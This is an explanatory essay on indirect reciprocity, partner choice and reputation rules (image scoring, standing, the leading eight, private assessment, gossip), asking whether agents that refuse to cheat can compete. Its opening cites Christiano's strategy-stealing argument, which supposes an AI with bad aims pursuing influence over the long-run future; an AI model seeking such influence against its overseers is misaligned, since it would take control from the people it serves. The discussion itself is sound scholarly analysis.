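# Reputation, partner choice and indirect reciprocity as rewards for agents that refuse to cheat

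## The question and the games used to study it

Indirect reciprocity and partner choice are two ways in which third parties repay good conduct. Under indirect reciprocity, people help those whom they know to have helped others. Under partner choice, they pick reliable partners and avoid or leave the ones who treat others badly. Biologists, economists and psychologists use both ideas to explain why people take trouble over strangers who may never return the favour. The same ideas bear on a practical question: can an agent that refuses to cheat hold its own among agents that have no such rule? ("Agent" here means anything that chooses between actions, whether a person, a firm, an animal or a computer program.)

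A rule against cheating removes options, which seems like a disadvantage. Suppose two traders have the same stock, skill and customers. One never misdescribes her goods, while the other lies about his whenever lying is more profitable. He can do everything she can, and he can also lie. She is a scrupulous agent, meaning one that refuses certain acts, such as cheating or exploiting others, even when they would be profitable and go unseen.

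The philosopher Joe Carlsmith raised this worry about the long-run future in a 2025 talk. He listed deontological constraints (rules that forbid a kind of act whatever it would gain) as one reason agents with good values might lose out to others. A ruthless competitor may be willing to lie, cheat and steal when a good agent is not, which may put the good agent at a disadvantage. He offered this as a possibility and did not estimate how large the disadvantage would be.

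Carlsmith was challenging the strategy-stealing assumption, which the AI researcher Paul Christiano set out in *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019). The assumption is that for any strategy an AI with bad aims could use to influence the long-run future, a similarly sized group of humans has a similar strategy that would give them about as much influence. The reasoning is that influence comes largely from money and other resources, which an agent with good aims can gather in the same way and spend differently.

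Christiano acknowledged that people may care about how they acquire resources, and that an agent "without such scruples could potentially pull ahead". He wrote that strong scruples probably break the assumption unless the majority can agree to crush anyone unscrupulous. He guessed that the overall effect would be small, but said he was not confident of it. Reputation might partly substitute for such an agreement if each party, for its own reasons, refuses to help or deal with known cheats.

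### Two games

Most of the theory uses a simple model called the donation game. A donor chooses whether to pay a cost c to give a recipient a benefit b, where b > c > 0. If the donor pays, the donor's payoff is −c and the recipient's is b. Otherwise, both get 0. *The Reciprocity Gradient* (2026) explains that reputation researchers like this game because it leaves out repayment by the recipient, which isolates how an observer revises an opinion of the donor after a single act.

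When two players act as donors to each other at the same time, they are in a prisoner's dilemma, the standard model of a conflict between private and common interest. Each player either cooperates (here, gives) or defects (keeps). The table shows what the row player earns, first in the usual letters, then in the terms of the donation game, then for b = 3 and c = 1.

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
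|---|---|---|
| **Player cooperates** | R = b − c = 2 | S = −c = −1 |
| **Player defects** | T = b = 3 | P = 0 |

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002) defines the dilemma by the order T > R > P > S and the condition that R exceeds the average of T and S, so that two players gain nothing by taking turns exploiting each other. The donation game meets both conditions, but it is a special case because a player gains exactly c by defecting, whatever the partner does. In other prisoner's dilemmas, the gain from defecting can be larger or smaller against a cooperator than against a defector.

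A player who reasons about one round therefore defects, and two such players earn 0 each where they could have had 2.

### Selection by payoff

Evolutionary game theory studies a population rather than individual players who reason about their choices. Each member follows a strategy, and strategies that earn more become more common. They spread through offspring in biology, and through people copying what works in a market or a culture. The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that "evolution" in these models often means change in beliefs and norms.

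The simplest rule for calculating a strategy's share of the next generation multiplies its current share by its average payoff and divides by the population's average payoff. Suppose half the population always cooperates, half always defects, they meet at random, and everybody starts from a base payoff of 5. Cooperators average 5.5 and defectors 6.5, so the population average is 6. The cooperators' share falls from 50% to about 46% in the next generation, and to about 42% in the one after. It keeps falling because defectors' payoff advantage stays at 1, the cost of giving. As cooperators disappear, both groups' payoffs fall, and the population average drops from 6 towards 5.

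Individual learning also leads to defection. In *Learning to cooperate in a changing world*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026) analysed programs that learn by trial and error to earn more reward. In a donation game with no earlier or later rounds, mutual defection was the only outcome in which every program was responding as well as it could to the others.

A strategy is evolutionarily stable if no rare alternative can invade once everyone uses it. Against the established strategy, a newcomer must either earn less than that strategy earns against itself, or earn the same and do worse against its own kind than the established strategy does against the newcomer. Defectors, who never help, meet this test because a lone cooperator among them earns −1 while they earn 0 from one another. Unconditional cooperators, who help everyone, fail it because a lone defector among them earns 3 while they earn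 2 from one another. A stable strategy isn't necessarily good for the population, since defectors earn nothing and still keep out a lone cooperator.

So the bare game confirms the worry about the scrupulous trader. If she survives, something outside the single encounter has to pay her.

### Three kinds of repayment

In direct reciprocity, the recipient of help repays the helper. For example, two neighbours might take turns minding each other's children on Fridays, and each would stop if the other did.

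Indirect reciprocity is help repaid by third parties who know of it. For example, a woman in a village often tows stranded cars. When her roof leaks, a man she has never helped spends an afternoon repairing it because he has heard that she helps others.

Partner choice means selecting whom to deal with, and leaving or avoiding those who treat others badly. For example, a plumber who doesn't pad her bills may get her next job from a friend of her last customer.

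In both the roof and the plumbing examples, a third party has heard good things about someone and acts on them. In *The benefits of being seen to help others*, Roberts, Raihani and colleagues (2021) criticize researchers for confusing such cases for years by using "indirect reciprocity" for any benefit that comes through a reputation. The two cases differ in what the third party gives up. The man who works on the roof loses an afternoon, while the plumber's new customer loses nothing by choosing her, because he needs a plumber anyway and an honest one is a better deal.

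A theory of indirect reciprocity must therefore explain why observers give something up to reward others, and why they keep doing so when they could choose not to. In partner choice, the chooser's self-interest explains the reward. Partner choice also has a different structure, which Roberts and colleagues describe in two stages. An agent first takes a loss to build a good record, then benefits from a relationship that suits both sides. The chooser uses the record to predict how the partner will behave. Direct reciprocity may well then sustain the relationship, so the same agent can receive more than one kind of repayment.

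### When refusing to cheat pays

One piece of accounting covers all three. Refusing to cheat pays when

**p × a × L > g**

Here g is the gain from cheating, p is the chance that future partners learn of it, and a is the chance that, once they have learned of it, the record stays attached to the cheat. L is the future value the cheat loses if both things happen. The left side is the expected loss from cheating, and the right side is the gain.

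Suppose a woman who sells refurbished phones online can make an extra 200 euros on a sale by passing off a worn battery as new. A ruined record would cost her 1,500 euros in later profits. She estimates a 0.4 chance (p) that the buyer finds out and tells others, and a 0.8 chance (a) that she would still be trading under the same name. Her expected loss from cheating is 0.4 × 0.8 × 1,500 = 480 euros, so honesty is more profitable. If the website lets sellers open new accounts freely and a drops to 0.2, the expected loss falls to 120 euros and cheating pays. The same happens if a stays at 0.8 but buyers rarely compare notes and p drops to 0.1. Honesty is more profitable only if p × a is above 200/1,500, or about 0.13.

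L depends on what other people do. If buyers ignore a bad record, L is zero however fast the news travels. L is also small for a seller who is about to retire. Under partner choice, it depends on whether customers can go to an honest seller instead.

The condition is rough because it treats one act of cheating at a time and assumes an agent that cares only about averages, but exact models give conditions of the same form. Geng and colleagues studied pairs of learners who play the donation game repeatedly and weight a reward one round away by a factor γ between 0 and 1. In one cooperative outcome, both learners play grim trigger, which cooperates until the partner defects and then never again. Both p and a equal 1, because the victim sees every move and the pair stays fixed. Cheating saves c once and forfeits b − c in every later round, so L is γ(b − c)/(1 − γ). This exceeds c exactly when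 γ > c/b, the paper's threshold. With b = 3 and c = 1, the learners must value the next round at more than a third of the present one.

Cooperation requires a higher γ when the strategy is forgiving. Win-stay, lose-shift returns to cooperation after one round of mutual defection, so a player who cheats forfeits b − c only once. The condition becomes γ > c/(b − c), or γ > 1/2 with the same numbers. Learners nonetheless robustly reached this strategy rather than grim trigger, because random exploration disrupts grim trigger. For reputation, the paper's threshold is γq > c/b, where q is the chance of seeing a partner's record. This is the accounting condition with p = q, a = 1, g = c and a loss of γb.

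### Unseen refusals

Reputation can reward only the refusals that others can learn about, but a scrupulous agent also refuses to cheat when no one could find out. The phone seller might have ten chances to cheat in a year. In six of them p is 0.4, as before, and in the other four p is zero because no buyer could ever trace the fault. A calculating rival refuses the six and takes the four, while the scrupulous seller refuses all ten. Their records are identical, so anyone who goes by records treats them alike, and the rival ends up ahead by the 800 euros he made from cheating.

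This selective cheat is a tougher competitor than a crude cheat, who cheats every time and soon loses his customers. Evidence that reputation ruins crude cheats doesn't show that it protects scrupulous agents from selective ones. It can protect them only if others can recognise an agent that refuses to cheat even when no one would see.

### Giving help and refraining from harm

The donation game measures generosity, which is different from refusing to lie or steal. Research has mostly overlooked this kind of refusal. In *How Exploitation Launched Human Cooperation*, Bhui, Chudek and Henrich distinguish cooperating by helping from cooperating by not exploiting, and argue that common experience has led scholars to focus on helping.

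In payoff terms, restraint and generosity look the same. In the theft game that Bhui and colleagues use, a player can either take t from a victim, who suffers damage d, or do nothing. Suppose t is 1, d is 3, and each of two players can rob the other. If neither steals, both get 0. If both steal, each gets −2. If only one steals, the thief gets 1 and the victim gets −3. Each of these payoffs is 2 less than the corresponding entry in the table above. Subtracting the same amount from every payoff doesn't change how the strategies compare, so a theorist can treat restraint as generosity with the zero point moved.

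Observers can see a gift and talk about it, but a theft that nobody committed gives them nothing to talk about. In the model, stealing from someone in good standing ruins the thief's reputation, but nobody notices when a player passes up a theft. Restraint therefore never improves her reputation and only keeps it from being ruined.

The paper describes villagers on the Fijian island of Yasawa, who hardly ever pay to punish one another in experiments. When someone persistently shirks communal work, gossip damages his reputation, and neighbours, often with old grudges, steal his crops. The community would normally investigate the thefts, but it ignores them when the victim has a bad reputation. A good reputation therefore protects villagers from theft, and the thieves who enforce the arrangement profit from it. Bhui and colleagues also collect psychological evidence that news of harmful acts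 changes reputations far more than news of kind ones, and that people condemn harm done by action more severely than equal harm done by inaction. So cheats may lose more standing than experiments on generosity would suggest.

There is little direct evidence. Umetani, Yamamoto and colleagues (2023), in *Individuals reciprocate negative actions revealing negative upstream reciprocity*, studied taking instead of giving, and found that people who had lost something to one person went on to take from another. Because this kind of retaliation harms bystanders regardless of their record, it gives nobody a reason to keep a clean one. *Evidence of direct and indirect reciprocity in network-structured economic games* reports experiments in which members of a community could give to, exploit or pay to punish one another. The researchers knew of no earlier empirical results on how exploitation and reputation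 interact. Players withheld gifts from those who had exploited them and paid to punish them, as direct reciprocity predicts. Across the community, however, people who exploited many others were punished neither more nor less, perhaps because much exploitation is covert. People punished neighbours with a reputation for selfishness more often, but did not exploit them more often, contrary to what the Yasawan pattern would suggest.

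## How image scoring repays help given to strangers

A third party who rewards a helper gives up an amount c and gets nothing back from the helper. Nowak and Sigmund (1998), in *Evolution of Indirect Reciprocity by Image Scoring / The Dynamics of Indirect Reciprocity*, proposed that she earns a reputation of her own by doing so. In an earlier model by Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson, help travelled around a closed loop, from A to B to C and back to A. They concluded that this could work only in small, long-lasting loops. Nowak and Sigmund replaced the loop with an image score, a public tally that rises when an agent helps and falls when it refuses. Anyone who can see a helper's score may then repay her.

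### The model step by step

At the start of a generation, every player has a score of 0. The computer draws two players at random for a single donation game, one as donor and the other as recipient. The donor's score goes up by one if she helps and down by one if she refuses. The recipient's score stays the same. The computer repeats this for m pairs.

A player's strategy is a whole number k, and the player helps if the recipient's score is at least k. In the simulations, scores ran from −5 to +5 and k from −5 to +6. A player with k = −5 is an unconditional cooperator, who helps everyone. A player with k = 6 is a defector, who helps nobody because no score gets that high. The strategies in between are discriminators of varying strictness. Those with k at 0 or below help newcomers, whose score is 0. Those with k at 1 or above help only players with a positive score, so if everyone starts at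 0 and uses one of these stricter strategies, nobody ever helps.

After the last pair, players leave offspring in proportion to their total payoff. A child inherits its parent's k but starts with a score of 0.

Nowak and Sigmund reported a run with 100 players and 125 pairs per generation, with b = 1 and c = 0.1. Each player took part in 2.5 meetings on average and almost never met the same partner twice, so direct reciprocity could not explain the result. The strategies started in random proportions. After 10 generations, players with k = −1, 0, 2 and 5 had become more common, including some with strict strategies. After 20, the leaders were k = −4, −1 and 0. By generation 150 almost everyone had k = 0, and by generation 166 every other strategy was extinct.

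The winning strategy, k = 0, is the strictest one that still helps newcomers. A defector's score drops to −1 the first time he is a donor and refuses to help. Players with k = 0 then stop helping him, while players with k = −4 keep helping him until he has refused several more times.

One run shows only that cooperation can win. Without mutation, every long run ended with a single strategy, either cooperative or defecting. Cooperation won more often when m was larger, because defectors then had more time to lose help because of their scores. About two meetings per lifetime were enough, even though a defector with two meetings loses help only if he is a donor first and a recipient second, which happens a quarter of the time.

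### How widely a reputation must be known

So far everyone knows everyone's score. Suppose instead that a player knows another's reputation with probability q, and otherwise gives him the benefit of the doubt. Nowak (2006), in *Five Rules for the Evolution of Cooperation*, derived the condition for cooperation from a meeting in which both players are donor and recipient at once. Two discriminators help each other and earn b − c each. A defector who meets a discriminator gives nothing, and receives b only if she doesn't know his reputation, so he earns (1 − q)b on average. Discriminators can keep defectors out if

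**b − c > (1 − q)b**

which simplifies to

**q > c/b**

The probability q of knowing someone's reputation must exceed the helper's loss divided by the recipient's gain. Hamilton's rule for help among relatives has the same form, with genetic relatedness in place of q.

Suppose a motorist can give a stranded driver a jump start, which takes her 10 minutes and saves him 100. On another day she could tow him to the next town, which takes her 80 minutes and again saves him 100. Drivers know each other's reputations half the time.

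| Average payoff in minutes, among discriminators | Jump start (b = 100, c = 10) | Tow (b = 100, c = 80) |
|---|---|---|
| Discriminator: b − c | 90 | 20 |
| Defector: (1 − q)b, with q = 0.5 | 50 | 50 |
| q needed to keep defectors out | above 0.1 | above 0.8 |

Reputation can therefore support small favours among people who barely know one another, but large sacrifices only where almost everyone's record is known.

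Discriminators also need to be fairly common before they can spread. A lone discriminator among defectors helps those whose records she doesn't know and gets nothing back. She earns −(1 − q)c while they earn 0, so selection works against her unless q is 1. With the jump-start numbers, discriminators earn more than defectors only when they make up more than a ninth of the population.

Taylor and Nowak (2007), in *Transforming the Dilemma*, extended the derivation to every prisoner's dilemma. The condition becomes q > (T − R)/(T − P). The numerator is what a cheat gains by exploiting a cooperator instead of cooperating with her, and the denominator is what he loses if she knows his record and defects too. With T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1, q must exceed one half. Below the threshold, defectors earn more whatever the mix of strategies.

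Those derivations cover a single meeting. In the 1998 model, where a reputation builds up over a lifetime, Nowak and Sigmund found that the average number of rounds must also exceed (bq + c)/(bq − c). With b = 1 and c = 0.1, this is about 1.2 rounds if everyone knows every score, 3 if q is 0.2, and 21 if q is 0.11. A community that only just satisfies q > c/b therefore also needs members who live for many rounds.

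Group size matters for the same reason. In another set of simulations, about ten randomly chosen onlookers saw each act, which is half of a group of 20 but only a tenth of a group of 100. Cooperative strategies averaged 90% of the population in groups of 20, 47% in groups of 50 and 18% in groups of 100, although players had the same number of meetings in each.

Nowak and Sigmund also studied how far discriminators should trust a stranger whose score they don't know. If discriminators made up more than c/b of the population, the more trusting ones earned more, because helping a stranger gave them a good score for the next round. Selection therefore favoured more and more trust, until discriminators helped every stranger. Nowak and Sigmund compare this initial help to an entrance fee.

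### Why cooperation comes and goes

Nowak and Sigmund then added mutation. One child in a thousand got a random strategy, and the simulation ran for ten million generations with 300 pairs in each. The population kept alternating between long periods of cooperation and shorter periods of defection.

The cycle starts when discriminators drive out defectors. Everyone left has a good score, so discriminators help everyone, just as unconditional cooperators do, and both earn the same. Selection therefore favors neither, and their proportions drift at random. Eventually unconditional cooperators become common. Defectors who appear then spread, because many players will help them whatever their score. Once most players are defectors, strict discriminators can spread again.

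In a simplified version with two rounds per lifetime and only good and bad scores, Nowak and Sigmund calculated how many discriminators it takes to eliminate defectors. With b = 1 and c = 0.1, defectors decline from the start if discriminators make up more than 20% of the population. Between about 11% and 20%, defectors spread at first by exploiting the unconditional cooperators. But discriminators stop helping defectors after the first round, so they lose less than unconditional cooperators do, and the discriminators' share grows until the defectors die out. Below about 11%, the defectors take over.

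Frequent invasions by defectors protect cooperation because each failed invasion in the middle range leaves more discriminators behind. If defectors rarely appear, drift has time to reduce the share of discriminators to below 11%, and the next invasion succeeds.

The drift depends on players always helping when they intend to. Nowak and Sigmund (2005) point out in *Evolution of Indirect Reciprocity* that if donors sometimes fail to help, through error or lack of means, selection holds the two kinds of cooperator in fixed proportions. Whether this mix can keep defectors out depends on other details, such as how the number of rounds varies.

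Helping everyone can thus undermine the system that rewards help. In the 1998 simulations, cooperation lasted much longer when there were no unconditional cooperators. These players earn as much as discriminators while defectors are absent, but the more of them there are, the less a player loses by having a bad score.

A scrupulous agent can refuse to help cheats without cheating them. The donation game has only two moves, so refusing a favour is the same as defecting, but elsewhere the two are different. A trader who never misdescribes her goods can still refuse to give a known swindler credit or recommend him to her customers. Her rule forbids lying to him but doesn't oblige her to do him favours. If her scruples did require her to help everyone, she would be an unconditional cooperator and would depend on other people to refuse help to cheats.

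### Leimar and Hammerstein's objection

In *Evolution of cooperation through indirect reciprocity* (2001), the biologists Olof Leimar and Peter Hammerstein pointed out that image scoring gives a selfish donor no reason to consider the recipient's score when deciding whether to refuse help. A refusal lowers the donor's own score whoever the recipient is, so she only needs to consider whether a better score is worth what she gives up by helping.

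Suppose a donor gives up c = 1 to give a recipient b = 3. A player's score is good or bad depending on her last decision as a donor, and everyone else is a discriminator who knows all the scores. If a donor refuses to help a known defector, she saves 1 but has a bad score until she is next a donor. If the two roles are equally likely and the game goes on for a long time, she will be a recipient once on average before then, so she loses 3 on average. She therefore does better to help the defector, just as she would a recipient with a perfect record.

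If everyone reasons this way, nobody refuses defectors and a bad score has no consequences. In 1998, Nowak and Sigmund simulated the extreme case, in which players could consider only their own score, and help occurred in fewer than 0.1% of meetings. When players could consider both their own score and the recipient's, they helped in 55% to 80% of meetings, depending on the setup. One successful strategy was to help recipients with good reputations only when the donor's own score was below 1, so the donor helped no more than necessary. However, these populations had only 20 or 100 members, and chance can have a large effect at that size.

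The derivation of q > c/b leaves out this problem because it assumes that discriminators always help each other, so a discriminator keeps her good reputation after refusing a defector. Under image scoring, she would lose it. Geng and colleagues found that their learning programs became discriminators under image scoring, but the programs could choose only how to treat recipients with good reputations, and the experiment made them refuse everyone else. Since the score depends only on what the donor does, the same incentive (γq > c/b) would lead a program to help recipients with bad reputations too, if it were free to choose.

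Leimar and Hammerstein concluded that image scoring could survive only under special conditions, such as drift in small groups. Chance can eliminate the other strategies in a small group and leave discriminators in place, even though selection doesn't favour them. Nowak and Sigmund add in their 2005 review that when a population is divided into groups, cooperative groups may outgrow the rest, which in extreme cases spreads cooperation without any indirect reciprocity. A simulation with many small groups can therefore make image scoring look more effective than it is.

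In the same review, Nowak and Sigmund accept that discriminating is paradoxical for a player who cares only about her own payoff. They describe refusal as a punishment that lowers the punisher's own payoff, and they find it plausible because people pay to punish in many other experiments. That may explain why humans discriminate, but it gives no reason to expect the same of an agent that calculates its own advantage. They also agree that image scoring is not evolutionarily stable, a view that *The Reciprocity Gradient* still presents as standard in 2026. They defend image scoring as a simple rule that can get cooperation started in unfavourable conditions and that relies on what observers see a donor do, not on stories about the recipient.

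A finer scale of reputation can help protect cooperation. *Indirect reciprocity with trinary reputations* (2012) tested image scoring with three levels against mutants that consider only their own score. These mutants help about half the time, which is often enough to keep getting help from the discriminators. But if a single refusal drops a player from the top level to the bottom, the mutants spend much of their time with a bad reputation, while discriminators at the top stay there because they keep helping. Cooperation can then resist the mutants, although it may develop from only a tiny fraction of starting populations.

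### What good standing changes

Leimar and Hammerstein's alternative comes from a 1986 book by the economist Robert Sugden. Everyone starts in good standing. A player loses it by refusing to help someone in good standing, but not by refusing someone in bad standing.

This gives the selfish donor her own reason to refuse defectors and help everyone else. With b = 3 and c = 1, she still saves 1 by refusing the known defector, but she no longer loses anything by it. If she refuses a player in good standing, she saves 1 and loses 3, as before. Drift is also less of a problem, because an unconditional cooperator gives up c each time she helps a recipient in bad standing and gains no standing by it. Discriminators therefore earn more than she does as long as some players are in bad standing.

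Good standing also handles mistakes better than image scoring does. Suppose Ana means to help but fails, and her image score turns bad. Ben refuses her because of it, and his score turns bad as well. Then Carla refuses Ben. The chain ends only when a donor doesn't know the recipient's score or helps regardless, so some ignorance and some unconditional cooperators can stabilise image scoring. Under good standing, Ben's refusal is justified, so the chain never starts. Panchanathan and Boyd found in *A tale of two defectors* (2003) that indirect reciprocity could not be based on image scoring once errors occurred, whereas good standing was evolutionarily stable.

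Later work has kept the idea of a justified refusal. Glynatsi, Hilbe and Murase (2025) list it in *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise* among the principles shared by the "leading eight", a family of stable rules that produce nearly full cooperation. Partner choice avoids the problem differently, because the chooser gives nothing up.

The drawback of good standing is that observers have to know a lot. To judge a refusal, they need to know the recipient's standing at the time, which depends on how the recipient had treated others. Nowak and Sigmund thought in 1998 that good standing was closer to how human communities work, but warned that a mistaken judgement could spread when information is incomplete. For example, a trader who turns away a swindler may lose her good name with everyone who doesn't know he cheats.

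## Rules for judging others and what happens when observers disagree

Observers use an assessment rule to decide whether an agent's act earns it a good or bad reputation. Theorists classify these rules by how much an observer has to know. For example, a trader who refuses to deal with a swindler keeps her good reputation only if observers take the swindler's record into account.

A first-order rule, such as image scoring, uses only what the donor did. A second-order rule also uses the recipient's reputation, so refusing to help a cheat can count differently from refusing to help an honest person. A third-order rule adds the donor's own reputation before the act. Under some third-order rules, a donor who refuses to help a cheat keeps a good reputation if she already had one, but doesn't gain one if she was a cheat herself.

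Observers need the extra knowledge to tell justified refusals from unjustified ones. Under image scoring, they condemn every refusal, so donors have no reason to refuse cheats. But if observers excused every refusal, donors could refuse everyone and keep their good reputations.

### The leading eight

If people are either good or bad, a third-order rule covers eight situations, because the donor and recipient can each have either reputation and the donor can help or refuse. Each situation can be judged good or bad, which allows 256 assessment rules. Donors can also follow any of 16 plans for when to help, which makes 4,096 combinations. In the early 2000s, the biologists Hisashi Ohtsuki and Yoh Iwasa searched these for stable, cooperative combinations and found the "leading eight".

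Glynatsi and colleagues set the eight rules side by side and list four principles that they share:

- **Maintenance of cooperation:** good donors help good recipients, and stay good by doing so.
- **Identification of defectors:** a donor who refuses a good recipient becomes bad.
- **Justified punishment:** a good donor can refuse a bad recipient and stay good.
- **Apology and forgiveness:** a bad donor becomes good again by helping a good recipient.

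These principles settle five of the eight verdicts. The rules differ only in the other three, which all concern bad recipients.

| Rule | Good donor helps bad recipient | Bad donor helps bad recipient | Bad donor refuses bad recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1, standing | good | good | bad |
| L2, consistent standing | **bad** | good | bad |
| L3, simple standing | good | good | good |
| L4 | good | bad | good |
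| L5 | **bad** | good | good |
| L6, stern judging | **bad** | bad | good |
| L7, staying | good | bad | bad |
| L8, judging | **bad** | bad | bad |

Simple standing and stern judging are second-order rules, because the donor's earlier reputation doesn't affect the verdict. Simple standing allows a donor to help or refuse a recipient with a bad reputation, while stern judging requires the donor to refuse.

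### What a good reputation is worth

Glynatsi and colleagues determine whether a rule is stable by calculating Δv, the difference between a player's expected long-run earnings with a good reputation and with a bad one. Under simple standing and stern judging, Δv is exactly b, because a reputation lasts only until the player next acts as a donor and so affects one turn as a recipient on average.

A donor then has to weigh c against the effect on her reputation. Helping pays when

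**(chance of a good reputation if she helps − chance if she refuses) × Δv > c**

A rule is evolutionarily stable if this holds whenever donors should help, and if the left side is smaller than c whenever they should refuse.

Suppose observers use stern judging and assign the wrong reputation 10% of the time, and that help has a benefit of b = 3 and a cost of c = 1. A donor who meets a good recipient has a 0.9 chance of a good reputation if she helps and a 0.1 chance if she refuses. Helping therefore raises her expected benefit by 0.8 × 3 = 2.4, which is more than the cost of 1, so she helps. With a bad recipient the chances are reversed, and helping would lower her expected benefit by 2.4, so she refuses. Stern judging is stable because both choices match its rule of helping good recipients and refusing bad ones. Image scoring fails the same test because helping a bad recipient also raises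 the donor's expected benefit by 2.4, so she would help when the rule is to refuse.

If observers misjudge a share μ of all acts, stern judging is stable when b/c > 1/(1 − 2μ). At a 10% error rate, b/c must exceed 1.25. The jump start in the previous section meets this condition with a ratio of 10, but the tow does not, because its ratio is exactly 1.25. Other mistakes raise this threshold. If donors also fail to help 10% of the time when they mean to, and observers mistake 10% of refusals for help, b/c must exceed 1.54.

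Simple standing has the same threshold as stern judging, but deviating from it lowers a player's payoff less on average, which may be why stern judging has done better in evolutionary simulations. L7 is stable over the widest range of errors. Under L7, a bad donor who meets a bad recipient can do nothing to restore her reputation, so a bad reputation lasts longer and Δv is larger.

### Donors who cannot bring themselves to refuse

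Under L2, L5, L6 and L8, a good donor who helps a bad recipient becomes bad herself. An agent whose scruples require her to help everyone therefore gives up c, and others then refuse to help her as if she were a cheat. Under the other four rules, she gives up c but keeps her good reputation.

How much she loses depends on how many people have a bad reputation. The table gives average payoffs from one turn as donor and one as recipient, with b = 3, c = 1 and everyone else a discriminator. The share of players with a bad reputation equals the error rate.

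| | 2% errors | 20% errors |
|---|---|---|
| Discriminator | 1.96 | 1.60 |
| Unconditional cooperator, simple standing | 1.94 | 1.40 |
| Unconditional cooperator, stern judging | 1.88 | 1.04 |

Even under stern judging, an agent who helps everyone loses little income when almost everyone is in good standing. She loses about a third of it when a fifth of the population is in bad standing.

Real observers may be milder. *Gradual reputation dynamics evolve and sustain cooperation in indirect reciprocity* reports an experiment in which people consistently rated helping as positive, and whether they accepted a justified refusal depended on the donor's earlier reputation. These judgments are closer to the rules that let a donor help anyone.

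### How one mistake divides observers

So far we have assumed that everyone shares the same opinion of each person. Under private assessment, each observer forms her own opinion, so observers can disagree. In *Evolutionary stability of cooperation in indirect reciprocity under noisy and private assessment*, Fujimoto and Ohtsuki (2023) use an example with three people to show how a single error starts to spread.

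Suppose Dora, Emil, Finn and Gita think well of one another and all use stern judging. Emil helps Dora, but Finn misreads what happened and decides that Emil is bad. When Emil next needs help, Finn refuses him and considers the refusal justified. The other three think Finn has refused a good man, so they judge Finn to be bad. Gita then refuses Finn. Dora and Emil approve, but Finn, who still thinks well of himself, now regards Gita as bad too. One misreading has made Finn disagree with the others about Emil, Gita and himself.

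Stern judging cannot correct this disagreement. If two observers disagree about a recipient, they will also disagree about the donor, because any act that one approves of is wrong to the other. If they agree about the recipient, they agree about the donor unless one of them makes a mistake. Old disagreements therefore carry over in full from recipients to donors, and new errors add to them. With a 2% error rate, two observers disagree about roughly 4% of people after everyone has been a donor once, 28% after ten times and 40% after twenty. The figure approaches 50%, the level expected if both observers judged at random.

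Fujimoto and Ohtsuki reach the same conclusion. Under stern judging, half the population considers any given person good, whether or not that person defects, so refusing to cheat earns an agent no better reputation. If receiving help is worth b = 3 and giving it takes c = 1 from the helper, discriminators help each other half the time and earn 1 on average. A defector also gets help half the time but gives none, and earns 1.5. Stern judging is never stable under these conditions, however large b is and however rare the errors are.

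Simple standing holds up much better. Two observers who disagree about a recipient still agree that a donor who helped him is good, so each act of help removes any disagreement about the donor. Fujimoto and Ohtsuki compared all 16 second-order rules and found that only simple standing could be stable with a high level of cooperation. If observers misjudge a small share e of acts, the share of meetings in which donors help is 1 − 2e, or 96% when e is 2%.

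Simple standing can be unstable when b/c is too high as well as when it is too low. With 10% errors, it was stable at b/c = 3 but not at 1.1 or 20. In that comparison, even players who meant to approve of everyone sometimes judged someone bad by mistake and refused to help him. *Indirect reciprocity under opinion synchronization* (Murase and Hilbe, 2024) considers rivals who help without fail and finds that, when errors are rare, simple standing is stable only if b is between c and 2c, which is a narrower range.

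When b exceeds 2c, an agent does better by helping even those it thinks badly of, because some observers may think well of them and would condemn a refusal. Disagreement therefore gives unconditional cooperators a small advantage over discriminators. With b = 3, c = 1 and a 2% error rate, they earn about 1.94 and discriminators about 1.92. But this lets unconditional cooperators spread, and defectors can follow. Murase and Hilbe note earlier findings that discriminators and unconditional cooperators can coexist and keep defectors out, although nobody knows whether such a mixture would survive a wider range of rivals.

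However, Fujimoto and Ohtsuki report that none of the leading eight, not even simple standing, sustained cooperation under private assessment in 2018 simulations by Christian Hilbe and colleagues. Those simulations measured how likely a strategy is to take over a population when chance plays a part, while Fujimoto and Ohtsuki asked whether a rare newcomer earns more than the established strategy. A rule can therefore resist invasion once everyone uses it but still have trouble becoming common.

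### Gossip and institutions

Murase and Hilbe proved that no cooperative rule is evolutionarily stable if observers' opinions are statistically independent. A donor who cares only about what a watching stranger will think of her would like to help recipients the stranger considers good and refuse those he considers bad. But if opinions are independent, she can't infer the stranger's view of a recipient from her own. She might as well ignore her own view, so her best plan is to help everyone or nobody, depending on what a good reputation is worth.

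One measure of agreement is the chance that one observer thinks well of a person, given that another does. In a population of 100 in which everyone watches every act and 2% of judgements are wrong, this chance is 0.5 under stern judging and about 0.98 under simple standing. So even observers who watch the same events may disagree, depending on the assessment rule they use.

Gossip is an obvious remedy for disagreement between observers. *Scientists develop new and more realistic model of human interaction* (2018), a news report on the simulations by Hilbe and colleagues, mentioned numerical evidence that communication reduces errors and increases cooperation. Kawakatsu, Kessinger and Plotkin (2023) modeled gossip precisely in *A mechanistic model of gossip, reputations, and cooperation*. Players first observe one another privately. Then a random player adopts another's opinion of a random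 third person, and this step repeats. Suppose one observer considers a person good. The chance that another observer considers that person bad falls from 1 − h to (1 − h)e^(−τ), where h is the share of good opinions and τ measures how long the gossip lasts.

A little gossip can make stern judging stable. With 2% errors, Murase and Hilbe's formula requires gossip to reduce that chance by only 5% for a favour like the jump start, where b/c is 10, by 18% if b/c is 3, and by 46% for the tow. With b/c at 3, gossip that is just sufficient for stability leads donors to help in only about 60% of meetings. If gossip lasts until τ = 1, which reduces the chance by 63%, they help in about 94%. The model assumes that everybody passes on an honest opinion, and liars would change these results.

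Another remedy is to pool opinions in an institution. In *Institutions of public judgment established by social contract and taxation* (2024), the members of an institution each judge a person, and the institution broadcasts a good reputation if at least a set number of them approve. Pooling can also reduce errors. If three members each make a mistake 10% of the time, independently, the majority is wrong only 2.8% of the time.

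Gossip and institutions may align opinions only locally. *Evolution of social norms for moral judgment* (2022) models a population divided into gossip groups, where members of each group share the same view of everyone but views can differ between groups. A trader might then have a good reputation in her own group and a bad one in another.

### Judging by more than one act

Observers can also reach agreement without talking to each other. In *The evolution of private reputations in information-abundant landscapes*, Michel-Mata, Kawakatsu and colleagues (2024) let each observer watch several of a person's acts before forming an opinion. The best simple rule was "look twice, forgive once", in which an observer watches two acts and considers the person good if at least one of them was good.

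Forgiveness is essential here. Suppose 10% of an honest donor's acts look bad by mistake. An observer who watches one act thinks badly of her 10% of the time. If he watches two and requires both to look good, this rises to 19%, but if he forgives one bad-looking act, it falls to 1%.

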